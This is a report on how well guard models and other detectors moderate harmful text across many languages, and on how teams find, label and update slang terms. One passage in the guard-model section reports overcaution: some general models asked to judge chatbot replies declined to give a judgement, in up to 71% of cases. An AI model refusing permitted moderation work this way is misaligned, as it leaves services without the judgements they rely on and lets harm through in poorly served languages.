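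Real conversations did about as well as translations on the outside tests, with less than a third as many samples. Translations were far better only on PolyGuard's own test, which came from the same English dataset as the translated training data. A developer who tests a guard model only on translated data could therefore overestimate how well it handles what people write. (The last column counts only harmful texts, so a model that flags more of everything would look better there.)

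### What coverage claims mean

A list of supported languages does not show how well a guard model works in each of them. PolyGuard's developers list 17 supported languages, and Qwen3Guard's developers list 119. For one multilingual evaluation, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* averages the scores for 30 languages into a single figure, which could hide a language in which the model fails.

Multilingual training helps with some texts. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents another moderation system, compares guard models on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts for testing toxicity detection. WildGuard, trained on English, has an F1 of 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. The largest Qwen3Guard model, which had multilingual training, has an F1 of 91.6 in English and 88.1 in Arabic in loose mode. On a harder test, however, the same model ranked Arabic hate speech only slightly above harmless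 texts that resemble it. An F1 of 88 on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model can moderate Arabic in general.

### Guard models in ten African languages

AfriGuard, which Azime and colleagues released in October 2026, tests whether models can tell safe from unsafe chatbot requests in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. The language model Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in the relevant countries, and native speakers checked whether they were plausible. For each scenario, Grok 3 then wrote two safe and two unsafe requests in English. Google's translation service translated the requests, and native speakers corrected the translations. Three native speakers labelled each request. The test set has about 1,000 requests per language.

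In one Swahili scenario, fraudsters pose as aid organisations for refugees in the Congolese city of Goma. The scenario includes a safe request for information on how to register a charity there and an unsafe request for a phishing email that appears to come from the United Nations refugee agency.

Nearly half of the guard models had an average F1 of 53.1% or less in the African languages. This average combines the F1 scores for safe and unsafe requests, weighted by the number of each. Random guessing would score around 50%, since about half of the requests are unsafe. Larger models did not always score higher. The 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma scored 53.1%, which was better than the 27-billion-parameter version.

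General language models mostly did better than guard models. Commercial models performed strongly, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English. The best open model was a version of Qwen3.5 adapted to African languages, with an F1 of 90.6%. Knowing the language therefore seems to matter more than specialised safety training, at least for requests as clear as these. The guard models may also have scored lower because their developers did not design them around AfriGuard's ten categories of harm.

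The guard models also made different errors. Llama Guard and WildGuard mainly missed harm, whereas the others mainly flagged safe requests. A service that switched models could therefore trade one type of error for the other without classifying text in the language any more accurately.

Azime and colleagues trained a small guard model, with 270 million parameters, on AfriGuard and a larger English set of African scenarios. They describe it as competitive with ShieldGemma, which has 9 billion parameters. However, ShieldGemma's score was low, and the small model had the advantage of training on requests produced in the same way as the test. Still, the result shows that a team with little computing power can build a usable starting point once it has suitable data.

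A general model can also fail as a detector by declining to answer. The researchers tried three models as judges of chatbots' replies and counted how often each returned no judgement, even after several attempts. For unsafe requests, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 5% of the time in English and 36% in the African languages. Claude Fable 5 failed 63% of the time in English and 71% in the African languages, while GPT-5.6 Sol almost never failed. A service that uses a general model for moderation must therefore decide how to handle messages that get no judgement. If it allows them, harmful messages will get through most often in the languages where the model is least reliable.

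Poor language skills can also make a chatbot look safer than it is. Some models gave no harmful help in African languages only because their replies were incoherent, incomplete or off topic. If an evaluator counts those replies as refusals, the model's safety score will be too high. A newer version that writes the language better may then give the harmful help that the older one could not.

AfriGuard probably makes detection look easier than it would be in a service for teenagers. A language model first wrote its requests in English, and the safe and unsafe requests often differ in what they openly ask for. Teenagers' messages to each other contain slang and banter, and whether they are harmful may depend on earlier messages.

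### Hate speech in Southeast Asian languages

In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) wrote short test cases in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. They translated 655 English sentence templates with language models, had native speakers edit the results, and inserted the names of groups that local experts had identified as targets of hate. They kept only the cases that three native speakers had all labelled the same way.

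They tested 12 general language models and then trained nine open ones on posts from existing hate-speech datasets, with up to 5,000 posts per language. The last two columns show how this training changed F1 for SeaLion, a model adapted to the region, and for Ministral, a general model.

| Language | Average F1 of 12 models | Best model (o3) | SeaLion after training | Ministral after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
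| Vietnamese | 77.6 | 87.6 | +7.7 | +4.9 |
| Indonesian | 74.2 | 89.0 | +4.2 | −10.0 |
| Thai | 71.3 | 80.2 | +3.7 | −2.0 |
| Tagalog | 66.7 | 82.6 | +15.7 | −0.4 |

The models performed worst in Tagalog on average. SeaLion gained most there from the training data, but the same data made Ministral worse in three of the four languages. Ng and colleagues suggest that unbalanced data contributed to such losses. For example, fewer than a third of the Indonesian training posts were hateful, compared with about two-thirds of the test cases. The Tagalog training posts were all about elections, a narrow basis for learning how people insult each other.

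Before the extra training, the models handled threats and slurs well but often flagged sentences that quoted hate to condemn it or negated a hateful statement. Training improved results on condemnations, but several models still did worse than chance. More labelled data therefore helps only if it includes the harmless uses that detectors mistake for harm.

The researchers also had a language model write new test cases in a more casual style. Native speakers accepted 61% of the Tagalog cases, compared with 85% of the edited translations. The standard for the new cases was stricter, because they also had to target the right group and test the right ability. Even so, a team that used such text unchecked would train or test its detector on many faulty examples. Neither set deliberately includes the mix of Tagalog and English that many Filipinos write.

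### Five detectors against native speakers

The test by Sabadin and colleagues, published in October 2026, compares detectors with people who speak the language. It covers eleven languages, using sentences from HateCheck and its multilingual version, which native-speaking experts wrote or checked. There are two sets of cases:

- Harmless look-alikes resemble hate on the surface. They include neutral mentions of a group, replies that quote hate to condemn it, negated hate and friendly swearing. The English set also has reclaimed slurs. Each language has between 882 and 973 of these cases.
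- Hate without marked words demeans a group without using a slur, a swear word or an open insult. Each language has between 138 and 145 of these cases.

A detector that relies on vocabulary will tend to miss hate speech and flag text that only resembles it. The researchers tested five open systems: the word list HurtLex, a multilingual toxicity classifier, two versions of Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters), and PolyGuard (7 billion parameters).

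They measured how well each detector ranked the hateful cases above the look-alikes, using AUC. The native speakers who had labelled the cases gave only yes-or-no answers, so the researchers calculated their balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of hateful cases recognised + share of harmless cases recognised) / 2

For yes-or-no answers, this measure equals AUC, so 0.5 is chance on both. The comparison slightly favours the detectors because AUC measures how well they rank examples across all thresholds, but in use they would also need a well-placed threshold.

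| Language | Native speakers | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Toxicity classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
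| Hindi (romanised) | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of detector and language, the detector scored 6 to 55 points below native speakers, and the 95% interval for the difference lay entirely above zero. The four exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and the three guard models in French. In French, the annotators had called 55% of the look-alikes hateful, so the standard set by native speakers was low, more because the cases were disputed than because the detectors were good.

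The human score for English, by contrast, is unusually high because the test set kept only cases where most annotators had agreed with the intended label. Leaving English out changes little, since 46 of the other 50 combinations still fall short.

In nine languages, the larger guard models had an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, the larger models stayed near chance, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages widened.

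Neither Arabic nor Hindi is a low-resource language by the researchers' definition, and both are among PolyGuard's 17 training languages. Native speakers scored 0.86 and 0.92, so people could tell the two sets apart. The alphabet may explain part of the failure in Hindi. Translation software normally writes Hindi in Devanagari, but these test cases are in Latin letters. Kabir and colleagues found that a Bangla classifier trained in one script did badly in the other. The Arabic result is harder to explain, but the cases are not translations of each other, so the Arabic ones may be more difficult for software.

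All three guard models were tested outside their intended task of judging requests to an AI system, so they might score higher on such requests. However, HateCheck has been public since 2021, so some of the models may have trained on it, which would raise their scores here.

Sabadin and Harding work for a company that develops harm detectors, and Kingston advises it, but they tested none of its products.

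### Why false positives alone can mislead

AUC measures how well a detector ranks text, but users are affected by what it flags, so this table shows the errors at the settings the researchers used. "Flagged" is the share of harmless look-alikes that a detector flagged, and "missed" is the share of hateful cases it did not flag.

| Detector | English: flagged | English: missed | Arabic: flagged | Arabic: missed | Romanised Hindi: flagged | Romanised Hindi: missed |
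|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% | 57.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% | 22.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

For the word list and all three guard models, romanised Hindi had the lowest false positive rate of the eleven languages. They also missed more hate in romanised Hindi than in any other language, except that the word list missed all the hate in both romanised Hindi and Arabic. A report that gave only false positives would leave out these misses and make Hindi speakers look the best treated. A detector that can't read a language may flag little text in it, whether harmful or harmless.

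Reporting only misses would be just as misleading, because the toxicity classifier missed relatively little hate in romanised Hindi but flagged more than half of the harmless cases.

A community can also face both more false flags and more missed hate, as PolyGuard's results in Arabic show. PolyGuard flagged a larger share of harmless look-alikes in Arabic than in any other language, and its miss rate there was almost three times that of any other language except romanised Hindi. Changing the threshold can't fix both errors, because PolyGuard barely ranks Arabic hate above its look-alikes.

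### Measuring a gap between languages

Subtracting the lowest error rate from the highest is a simple way to compare languages, but the gap would be above zero even if a detector worked equally well in every language, because some test sets contain more difficult cases by chance.

Suppose a detector's true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages, and a team tests 100 cases in each. The measured rates will vary around 10% with a standard deviation of

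√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

where p is the true error rate and n is the number of cases. Among ten such measurements, the highest and lowest are on average about 3.08 standard deviations apart. The expected gap is therefore 3.08 × 3, or about 9.2 points. A typical result would be around 5% in the luckiest language and 15% in the unluckiest, although the detector serves both equally well.

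Simulations by Sabadin and colleagues show how this gap from chance alone depends on the size of the test.

| Cases per language | 5 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 points | 9.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 6.5 points | 7.9 points |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 4.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 800 | 2.5 points | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

Adding languages makes the chance gap larger. Adding cases shrinks it slowly, since halving it takes four times as many.

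A team needs about 200 test cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting that one language has a 20% error rate when the others have 10%. If that language's error rate is 15%, the team needs about 800. For each type of harm, it needs this many harmful cases to measure missed harm and this many harmless cases to measure false alarms. A test of ten languages and three types of harm would therefore need 12,000 cases to detect the 10-point difference and 48,000 to detect the 5-point difference.

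Harmful examples are the hardest to collect. If 1% of a service's messages are harmful, annotators would have to read about 20,000 random messages in each language to find 200 harmful ones. Keyword search is faster, but it mostly finds harmful messages that use terms people already know to search for.

A team can use shuffling to check whether a gap in error rates between languages is larger than chance would produce. It pools the correct and incorrect results from all the languages, randomly reassigns them so that each language keeps its original number of cases, and recalculates the gap. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. Sabadin and colleagues recommend publishing the average gap from shuffling beside the real gap, along with each language's error rate, number of cases and 95% interval.

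The bootstrap, a more familiar method, is unreliable here. It resamples the existing results to estimate an interval around the gap between the highest and lowest values. That gap can't be negative, and in the researchers' simulations the interval never included zero when the true gap was zero. When the true gap was 10 points, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so only 64% to 76% of the time.

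Similar test cases also provide less information than the same number of independent cases. The hateful cases in the eleven-language test came from only about 20 templates per language, where a template could be, for example, one sentence repeated with different groups. If a detector fails on one version, it will probably fail on the others. The researchers therefore shuffled whole templates, which made the gap in misses expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent cases. AfriGuard has a milder form of this problem because each scenario produced four requests.

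Even after this correction, the differences in miss rates were larger than chance would explain. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap between English and romanised Hindi was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. Without Hindi, the gap between English and Arabic was still 54.9 points, compared with 20.1. The same model's gap in false positives was only 11.2 points, close to the 11.6 expected by chance. A team that measured only false positives, even carefully and with the right statistics, could therefore conclude that the model treated all eleven languages alike, although it missed nine times as much hate in romanised Hindi as in English.

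### Human moderators by language

Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them, which works only if the platform employs such reviewers.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to break down their moderation staff by each official language of the member states and to describe the moderators' linguistic expertise, as DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains. INACH, a network of organisations that counter online hate, compared reports that Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube published between December 2024 and April 2025. It found very limited moderation capacity for smaller languages.

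The number of moderators for a language is hard to interpret without knowing how much people post in it, so *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* combines six platforms' disclosures with estimates of how much content each language has. The smaller platforms had no moderators for the national languages of millions of EU users. Across the platforms, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English. These are among the world's most widely spoken languages, so a shortage of speakers can't explain the difference.

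Very small teams also can't cover every hour of the week. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one moderator on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours each. A platform with two moderators for a language will leave urgent messages waiting at night or have someone judge them through machine translation.

The public data also have large gaps. The breakdown covers only official EU languages, so platforms don't have to give figures for Hausa, Tagalog or Amharic. The EU also runs a database in which platforms record individual moderation decisions. *Trading nuance for scale* analysed 439 million of these records from eight platforms and found that software had made the vast majority of them. But the database doesn't record language, so researchers can't use it to compare error rates between languages. In early 2026, platforms published their first reports in a common format (European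 Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation*, 2026). This should at least make the staffing figures easier to compare.

Weak moderation in a language can have grave consequences. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment, commissioned by Facebook, that concluded the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's systems failed to detect and respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Neither case separates the effect of a detector from the effects of staffing or company policy. But a platform has little way of knowing that anything is wrong when it receives few flags in a language that its detector can't process and none of its employees read.

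## Finding new terms and labelling them

Before a detector can learn a new term, a team has to notice the term, collect messages that contain it and decide what it means in each one. The team must also choose who labels the messages, what to do when labellers disagree and when to check the term again.

### Spotting a candidate

One way to find new terms is to look for bursts, or sudden rises in frequency. A burst is obvious when the word itself is new and goes from no uses a week to 200. But if people already write "cook" 10,000 times a week, 200 uses in a new sense raise its frequency by only 2%. Words also become more common for harmless reasons, as "snowflake" may every winter.

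Another way to find new terms is to look for words missing from a list of known ones. Rossini and van der Plas (2026), in *From 124 Million Tokens to 1,021 Neologisms*, compared 527 million Reddit posts with a list of 16.3 million forms recorded before 2015. The posts contained 124.6 million distinct strings, mostly noise such as typos and words run together. Rules about spelling, frequency and language cut these to 174,973. Three language models then voted on each string, and a fourth checked those classified as new words, which left 1,021. Rossini judged 599 of these to be genuine new words or names.

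The search also missed 33 of 53 words known to have appeared after 2015. It discarded "rizz" because the same string had earlier been a character's name, and "doggo" because Wiktionary listed it with another meaning. By design, it can't find phrases such as "touch grass", spellings with symbols such as "$3X", or old words with new meanings such as "Karen". It also misclassified Tagalog-English forms such as "naghost" as English coinages. Much youth slang, algospeak and mixed-language text takes one of these forms.

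Software can find new meanings by comparing the words that tend to appear around a word in older and newer text. If "cook" starts to appear near "bro" and "lmao" instead of "dinner", its meaning may have changed. *The BD-LSC Dataset* (Aloraini and Batista-Navarro, 2026) reports that the best English system in a 2020 competition was right 73% of the time about whether a word's meaning had changed between the 19th and 20th centuries. A system tracking slang has far less text and time to work with.

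Neighbours of known coded terms can also reveal unknown ones. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested this on dog whistles, phrases that seem innocent to most readers but carry a hateful message for insiders. On seven million tweets, the best version of a widely used neighbour method had a precision of 3.0% and found 1.5% of the target terms (its recall). A newer method, which finds posts similar to those with known terms and then extracts terms from them, scored 2 to 20 points higher on a measure that combines precision and recall. Real traffic would be harder because dog whistles are rarer there, whereas about one in seven of these tweets contained a known one. The approach also depends on the known terms it starts from, so it may miss a new insult that has little in common with them.

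User reports can reveal harm that no word search would find, but they are incomplete. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, which describes a system at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) note that people under-report many harms and that some don't report content they were looking for. Across the policies they measured, the amount of violating content that users saw correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. A child who trusts a groomer, or someone who relies on a self-harm community, has little reason to report anything.

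Young informants can explain phrases and ironic meanings that software overlooks. Mehta and Giunchiglia monitored platforms and also ran focus groups with their 24 young participants. But a group of that size mainly knows the slang of its own friends, games and region, and young people may not mention terms they find embarrassing.

### What it costs to check candidates

For the Korean benchmark KoNeoBench, software extracted 1,627,371 candidate words from news articles collected for its 2020 to 2024 surveys. Lee and colleagues report that filtering and expert review left only 1,269, or about one in 1,280. A person spending ten seconds on each candidate would need about 4,500 hours to read them all, so software has to remove most of them first.

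Experts found another 516 words by searching for phrases that introduce an unfamiliar term, such as "so-called x". Automatic extraction alone would have missed these words, which make up 29% of the final list of 1,785.

A team looking for teenage slang could expect different numbers, because news articles are edited and journalists often explain new words, while teenagers rarely write "so-called" before their own slang. The Korean project also excluded forms containing digits or symbols and expressions used only within particular groups, both of which a safety team would want to keep.

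A candidate term also needs evidence that people share its harmful meaning. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Chinese candidates from slang websites, existing datasets and comments on the social network Weibo. They gave a language model the top nine Google results for each candidate and kept the term only if the model found a harmful meaning in those results. Human reviewers then checked every entry, and different reviewers rechecked it. The final list has 974 terms, including "Android", which can be an insult for someone seen as low-status.

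This check helps exclude meanings that only one person uses, but it works only after somebody has explained the term on the public web. It would reject an insult that spread through one school's group chats last week. For such a term, several independent informants may be better evidence than a search engine.

### Collecting enough uses

Suppose a term appears in 200 of a service's 1,000,000 messages, or 0.02%. A random sample of 5,000 messages would contain an average of one use, and there is a 37% chance that it would contain none. The team would have to read about 250,000 randomly chosen messages to collect 50 uses. Searching for the term would find all 200, as long as people spell it as expected.

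Random sampling requires a lot of labelling to find even hate in general. For *HateDay*, three people labelled each tweet in random sets of 20,000, with one set for each language or country. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, or about 140 per set.

Targeted sampling solves this problem but distorts estimates of prevalence, or how common something is. Suppose the team labels all 200 messages with the term and 4,800 random others, and finds 40 harmful messages in the first group and 48 in the second. The term appears in 4% of the sample, which is 200 times its real share. Harmful messages make up 1.8% of the sample, compared with 1% of the randomly chosen messages.

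To correct this, the team can weight each message by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated prevalence = total weight of harmful messages / total weight of all messages

The 200 messages with the term were certain to be selected, so each has a weight of 1. Each of the other 4,800 represents 999,800 / 4,800, or about 208, messages. The estimate is (40 × 1 + 48 × 208.3) / 1,000,000, or 1.0%.

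Pinterest's system uses the same correction. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from existing safety models, and a small added constant gives low-scoring items a chance too. But if those models don't recognize a new term, they will give low scores to harmful messages that contain it, and few of those messages will enter the sample, even though the weights keep the overall estimate unbiased.

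Weights also can't correct a sample in which some messages had no chance of selection. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) points out that a dataset built only from keyword searches is limited to words its creators remembered. *ConvAbuse* (2021), a study of abuse aimed at chatbots, compromises by sorting conversations into six groups by the share of sentences that contained listed words, from none to 25%, and sampling at random from each group.

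The kind of sample also affects how good a detector appears to be. *HateDay* reports average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The mean score was 9.4% on the random tweets and 40% on existing academic datasets. Part of this gap exists because hate is rarer in the random tweets. A team therefore needs a targeted sample to learn how people use a term, and a random or properly weighted one to estimate how its detector will perform.

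### Recording every sense

An entry that labels "ate" only as "harmless slang" would soon cause errors. The next table shows a fuller record for "you ate that up", using the two exchanges described earlier and invented dates.

| | Praise | Mockery |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "OMGG you ate that up fr" | "You ate that up ig" with a skull emoji |
| Helpful context | The recipient says thanks | "ig", the skull, others joining in |
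| First seen by the team | March 2024 | January 2025 |
| Last confirmed | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Evidence | 60 messages, five informants | 12 messages, four informants |
| Next review | November 2027 | February 2027 |

Cui and colleagues recorded each term's old meaning, current meaning and origin, with an explanation and an example, but no date. A detector team needs dates to know which training examples may be outdated.

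Aloraini and Batista-Navarro recorded which meanings of 79 English words occurred in 1980–1999, 2000–2009 and 2010–2020. They counted a meaning as present in a period if it had at least five unambiguous uses. They accepted a meaning from Urban Dictionary, which anyone can edit, only if another source confirmed it.

A rule like this can make a sense seem to disappear when there is too little text. For example, the use of "mammy" in brand names and titles is recorded as present in the first period, absent in the second and present again in the third, but the second period has only 22 examples of the word. If a tenth of all its uses had this sense, 22 examples would include five or more of them only about 6% of the time. "Not found in 22 uses" would be a more accurate entry than "absent".

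The source of the text can also make a sense look new. The text for the first two periods comes from a collection of published American English, and the text for the third comes from Twitter. Some senses that seem to appear after 2010 may be older senses that people rarely used in print.

A record of slang can quickly become incomplete. For example, the entry for "eat", based on data that end in 2020, lists six senses, including "defeat" and "annoy", but not the compliment in "your solo ate".

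### Who should label

The person who best understands a term may be the wrong person to read hundreds of abusive messages that contain it.

| Labellers | Accuracy | Cost | Exposure to distressing material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | Best on their own generation's slang | Payment, consent and supervision | The greatest concern, especially for minors |
| Parents | Often miss risks in slang | Payment and recruitment | Adults can consent, but may need support |
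| Professional moderators | Know the policy but often miss risks in slang | Wages and training | Repeated, as part of the job |
| Native speakers | Essential for dialects and mixed text, but vary by age and region | High where few are available | The same as for other adults |
| Language models | Uneven, and weak on rare or recent terms | Lowest | None, except for people who check the results |

In some studies, young people have labelled messages from their own conversations. *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025) describes research, approved by an ethics board, in which 173 people aged 13 to 21 uploaded their private Instagram messages and judged the type and level of risk. In a study of LGBTQ+ youth, *Examining the Unique Online Risk Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes* (2024), participants flagged 1,468 unsafe messages in 808 of their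 conversations. The researchers then analysed all 216,332 messages in those conversations.

This method gives researchers the recipient's own judgement without showing a child any stranger's abuse, but it can still make someone relive a painful exchange. The conversations also contain other people's messages, so one participant's consent isn't enough to resolve the privacy concerns.

Young people can also supply the material for adults to label. For *YouthSafe* (2025), researchers interviewed 11 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and four young adults about their chatbot conversations. They obtained consent from parents and agreement from the teenagers, and explained the study in age-appropriate language. Participants chose which parts of their chats to share, could withdraw at any time and received a $15 gift card. Trained adult volunteers labelled the 3,999 extracts, 918 of them as unsafe.

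Having adults label the messages spares minors that work, but the adults may misinterpret slang. Young people could first explain each term using mild examples, and adults could then use those explanations to label the disturbing messages. Reading such messages can harm even people who have consented to it, so anyone doing this work should also be able to skip messages, take breaks and get support.

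Parents can help decide what is suitable for a child, even if they don't know the slang. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' replies, uses a panel of 30 parents for most risks and clinicians for clinical ones, and asks them to judge from the point of view of the people at risk. Annotators still disagreed about which of two replies was better in 29.2% of 120 comparisons, so being a parent doesn't guarantee a consistent standard.

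A team can also select adults for their experience of online language. *Chinese Cyberbullying Detection* (2025) used annotators who had been on social media for more than five years and spent over 20 hours a week online. These annotators probably know more current insults than most adults, but may also have become used to them.

Being a native speaker is not always enough to label a term correctly, as the regional meanings of "aboki" showed. For AfriGuard, Azime and colleagues added an expert in the language to the three native speakers when deciding the type of harm. A team labelling slang would also have to match annotators by age. Annotators' beliefs about a dialect and its speakers also affect their labels.

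### Language models as annotators

Labelling with a language model is much cheaper than labelling by people. If three people each label 5,000 messages at 30 seconds per message, the work takes 125 hours in total. One pass over the same messages by GPT-6 Sol would cost about $6, based on its price on HateCheck. Dobi and colleagues report that at Pinterest, labelling with a language model was about 15 times as fast as human review, cost less than a tenth as much, and produced decisions of comparable quality.

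Those savings depended on human checks. Before using a model's labels for a policy, the team compared them with the majority vote of three people, and it kept monitoring the labels' quality. Pinterest also had its policies before labelling began, but a new slang term may have no agreed description to put in a prompt.

Models can disagree widely about unfamiliar words. Three models classified the 174,973 Reddit strings and all agreed on only 45.8% of them. Llama called 12.2% of the strings new words and Mistral 6.6%, but Claude Haiku 4.5, which checked their work, accepted only 0.5%. Voting can cancel out such differences, but it doesn't help if every model's training data ended before the term appeared.

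The prompt can matter as much as the model. The small model that Franzese and colleagues used to check dictionary definitions kept 522 of 2,503 words, but it kept 2,427 when the prompt also included worked examples and quotations.

Even a small error rate can produce badly wrong estimates when harm is rare. If a labeller recognises a share r of harmful texts and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then

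measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

If 0.1% of messages are harmful and a model flags all of them, but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will estimate the harmful share at about 0.2%, twice the true figure. The same error rate would hardly matter among the 200 messages that contain the new term, because 40 of them are harmful. The main risk there is that the model assigns the term the wrong meaning and makes the same mistake in most of them.

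### When labellers disagree

Disagreement between annotators comes from an error when one of them has missed a fact, such as what a word means or who is speaking. It reflects a real difference in judgment when they have the same information but interpret the message differently, or agree on its meaning but not on whether it is harmful.

Asking annotators about meaning and harm separately helps to show which of the two they disagree on. In Aloraini and Batista-Navarro's study, two people who labelled word senses independently agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.86 and 0.92, and a third person settled the remaining disagreements. Kappa was far lower for the harassment labels in Lu and colleagues' study of Instagram messages. The tasks and texts differed, but the contrast suggests that annotators who share a dictionary will still sometimes disagree about harm.

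Suppose three teenagers all call "you ate that up ig" with a skull emoji harmful, while five of six adults call it harmless. A majority vote would label it harmless, five to four. The team could show the adults other examples of the phrase used as mockery. If the adults change their answers, they had misunderstood the phrase, and the label should change. If they recognise the mockery but consider it ordinary teasing, the two groups agree on the meaning but disagree about whether it is harmful.

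In that case, the team can record each group's judgement separately, noting that 100% of the teenagers and 17% of the adults found the message harmful. A detector could learn to predict both figures, and a school could give more weight to the teenagers' judgement when looking for bullying between pupils. A single majority label would hide the difference. If adults alone did the labelling, they would mark as harmless every message that only Li and colleagues' young participants considered toxic.

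Keeping each group's labels separate requires more annotators. If three out of three teenagers find a message harmful, the true share among teenagers could still be as low as about 30%. Members of a group also disagree with each other, so a single figure for teenagers can hide differences of dialect, gender or friendship group. Even with separate figures, the service still has to decide whether to act on the message.

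Majority voting makes more sense when a written policy defines the answer. For *HateDay*, annotators practised on sets of 100 posts until their agreement reached a fixed level, and had to follow detailed guidelines rather than their own views. All three then agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but the remaining 6.6% is more than nine times the share of hateful tweets. Many of those disagreements may have been about whether a tweet was offensive, not whether it was hateful.

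Some messages can't be labelled reliably without more context. Among the tweets labelled harmless that detectors scored as most hateful, *HateDay* describes replies that might turn out to be hateful if the earlier messages were known. A "can't tell" label would record this uncertainty instead of forcing annotators to guess and adding their guesses to the training data.

### Setting a date for review

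Each annual Korean survey covers articles from July to the following June, so almost a year may pass between a word's first appearance and the end of its survey. That pace is reasonable for a dictionary but slow for an insult spreading through a game. A team might review a fast-spreading term after three months and a stable one after a year, though these intervals are only starting points. A sudden rise in use, a cluster of reports or a warning from young informants should trigger an earlier review.

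A review can be small if the change is large. If the harmful share of a term's uses has risen from 5% to 40%, a random sample of 50 recent uses will contain about 20 harmful ones instead of two or three. A rise from 5% to 10% would add only two or three, which could easily be chance, so reviewers would need several hundred uses to detect it.

If a word's harmful sense seems to have fallen out of use, the team should keep the entry and record when it last saw that sense. The word may still be an insult in another community, and the team can use the dates to find old examples that need checking before anyone retrains the detector on them.

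## Updating a detector without losing accuracy

Once a team has labelled current uses of a term, it can put those labels to work in five ways.

| Method | What changes | Time to take effect | Main cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a word list | One entry | Seconds | Checking the entry | Every use of the word gets the same treatment |
| Retrain from scratch | Everything the team trains | A minute to most of a day, after labelling | Labels, plus computing for large models | Old labels outweigh new ones |
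| Continue training on recent data | The existing detector | Minutes to hours, after labelling | Labels, plus a store of old examples | The detector loses older skills |
| Supply definitions or examples with each message | The prompt | As soon as someone saves the entry | Extra computing for every message | The lookup finds nothing, or the wrong meaning |
| Rewrite the policy | The prompt | As soon as someone saves the edit | Extra computing for every message | The model ignores the new rule, or applies other rules differently |

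A word-list entry flags every use of a term, so its precision is the share of those uses that are harmful. If 60% are harmful, 40% of the flags will be wrong, and if only 5% are harmful, 95% will be wrong. An entry is therefore safer as a temporary way to send messages to a slower model or a moderator than as a reason to remove them.

### When old labels outweigh new ones

Suppose a team has 100 old labels for a term, 5 of them harmful, but 60% of the term's uses are now harmful. If the team adds n new labels to the old ones, the harmful share of its training examples will be about

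(5 + 0.6n) / (100 + n)

This reaches 50% only when n is 450. The table compares pooling all the labels with using only the new ones, with approximate 95% margins of error.

| New labels | Harmful share, old and new pooled | Harmful share, new labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 21% | 60%, give or take 15 points |
| 100 | 33% | 60%, give or take 10 points |
| 450 | 50% | 60%, give or take 5 points |

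Forty new labels are enough for the team to tell that harmful uses are common, as long as it leaves out the old labels. At 30 seconds per label, 40 labels take one person 20 minutes and 450 take almost four hours. Outdated labels reduce accuracy most in short messages such as "ok snowflake".

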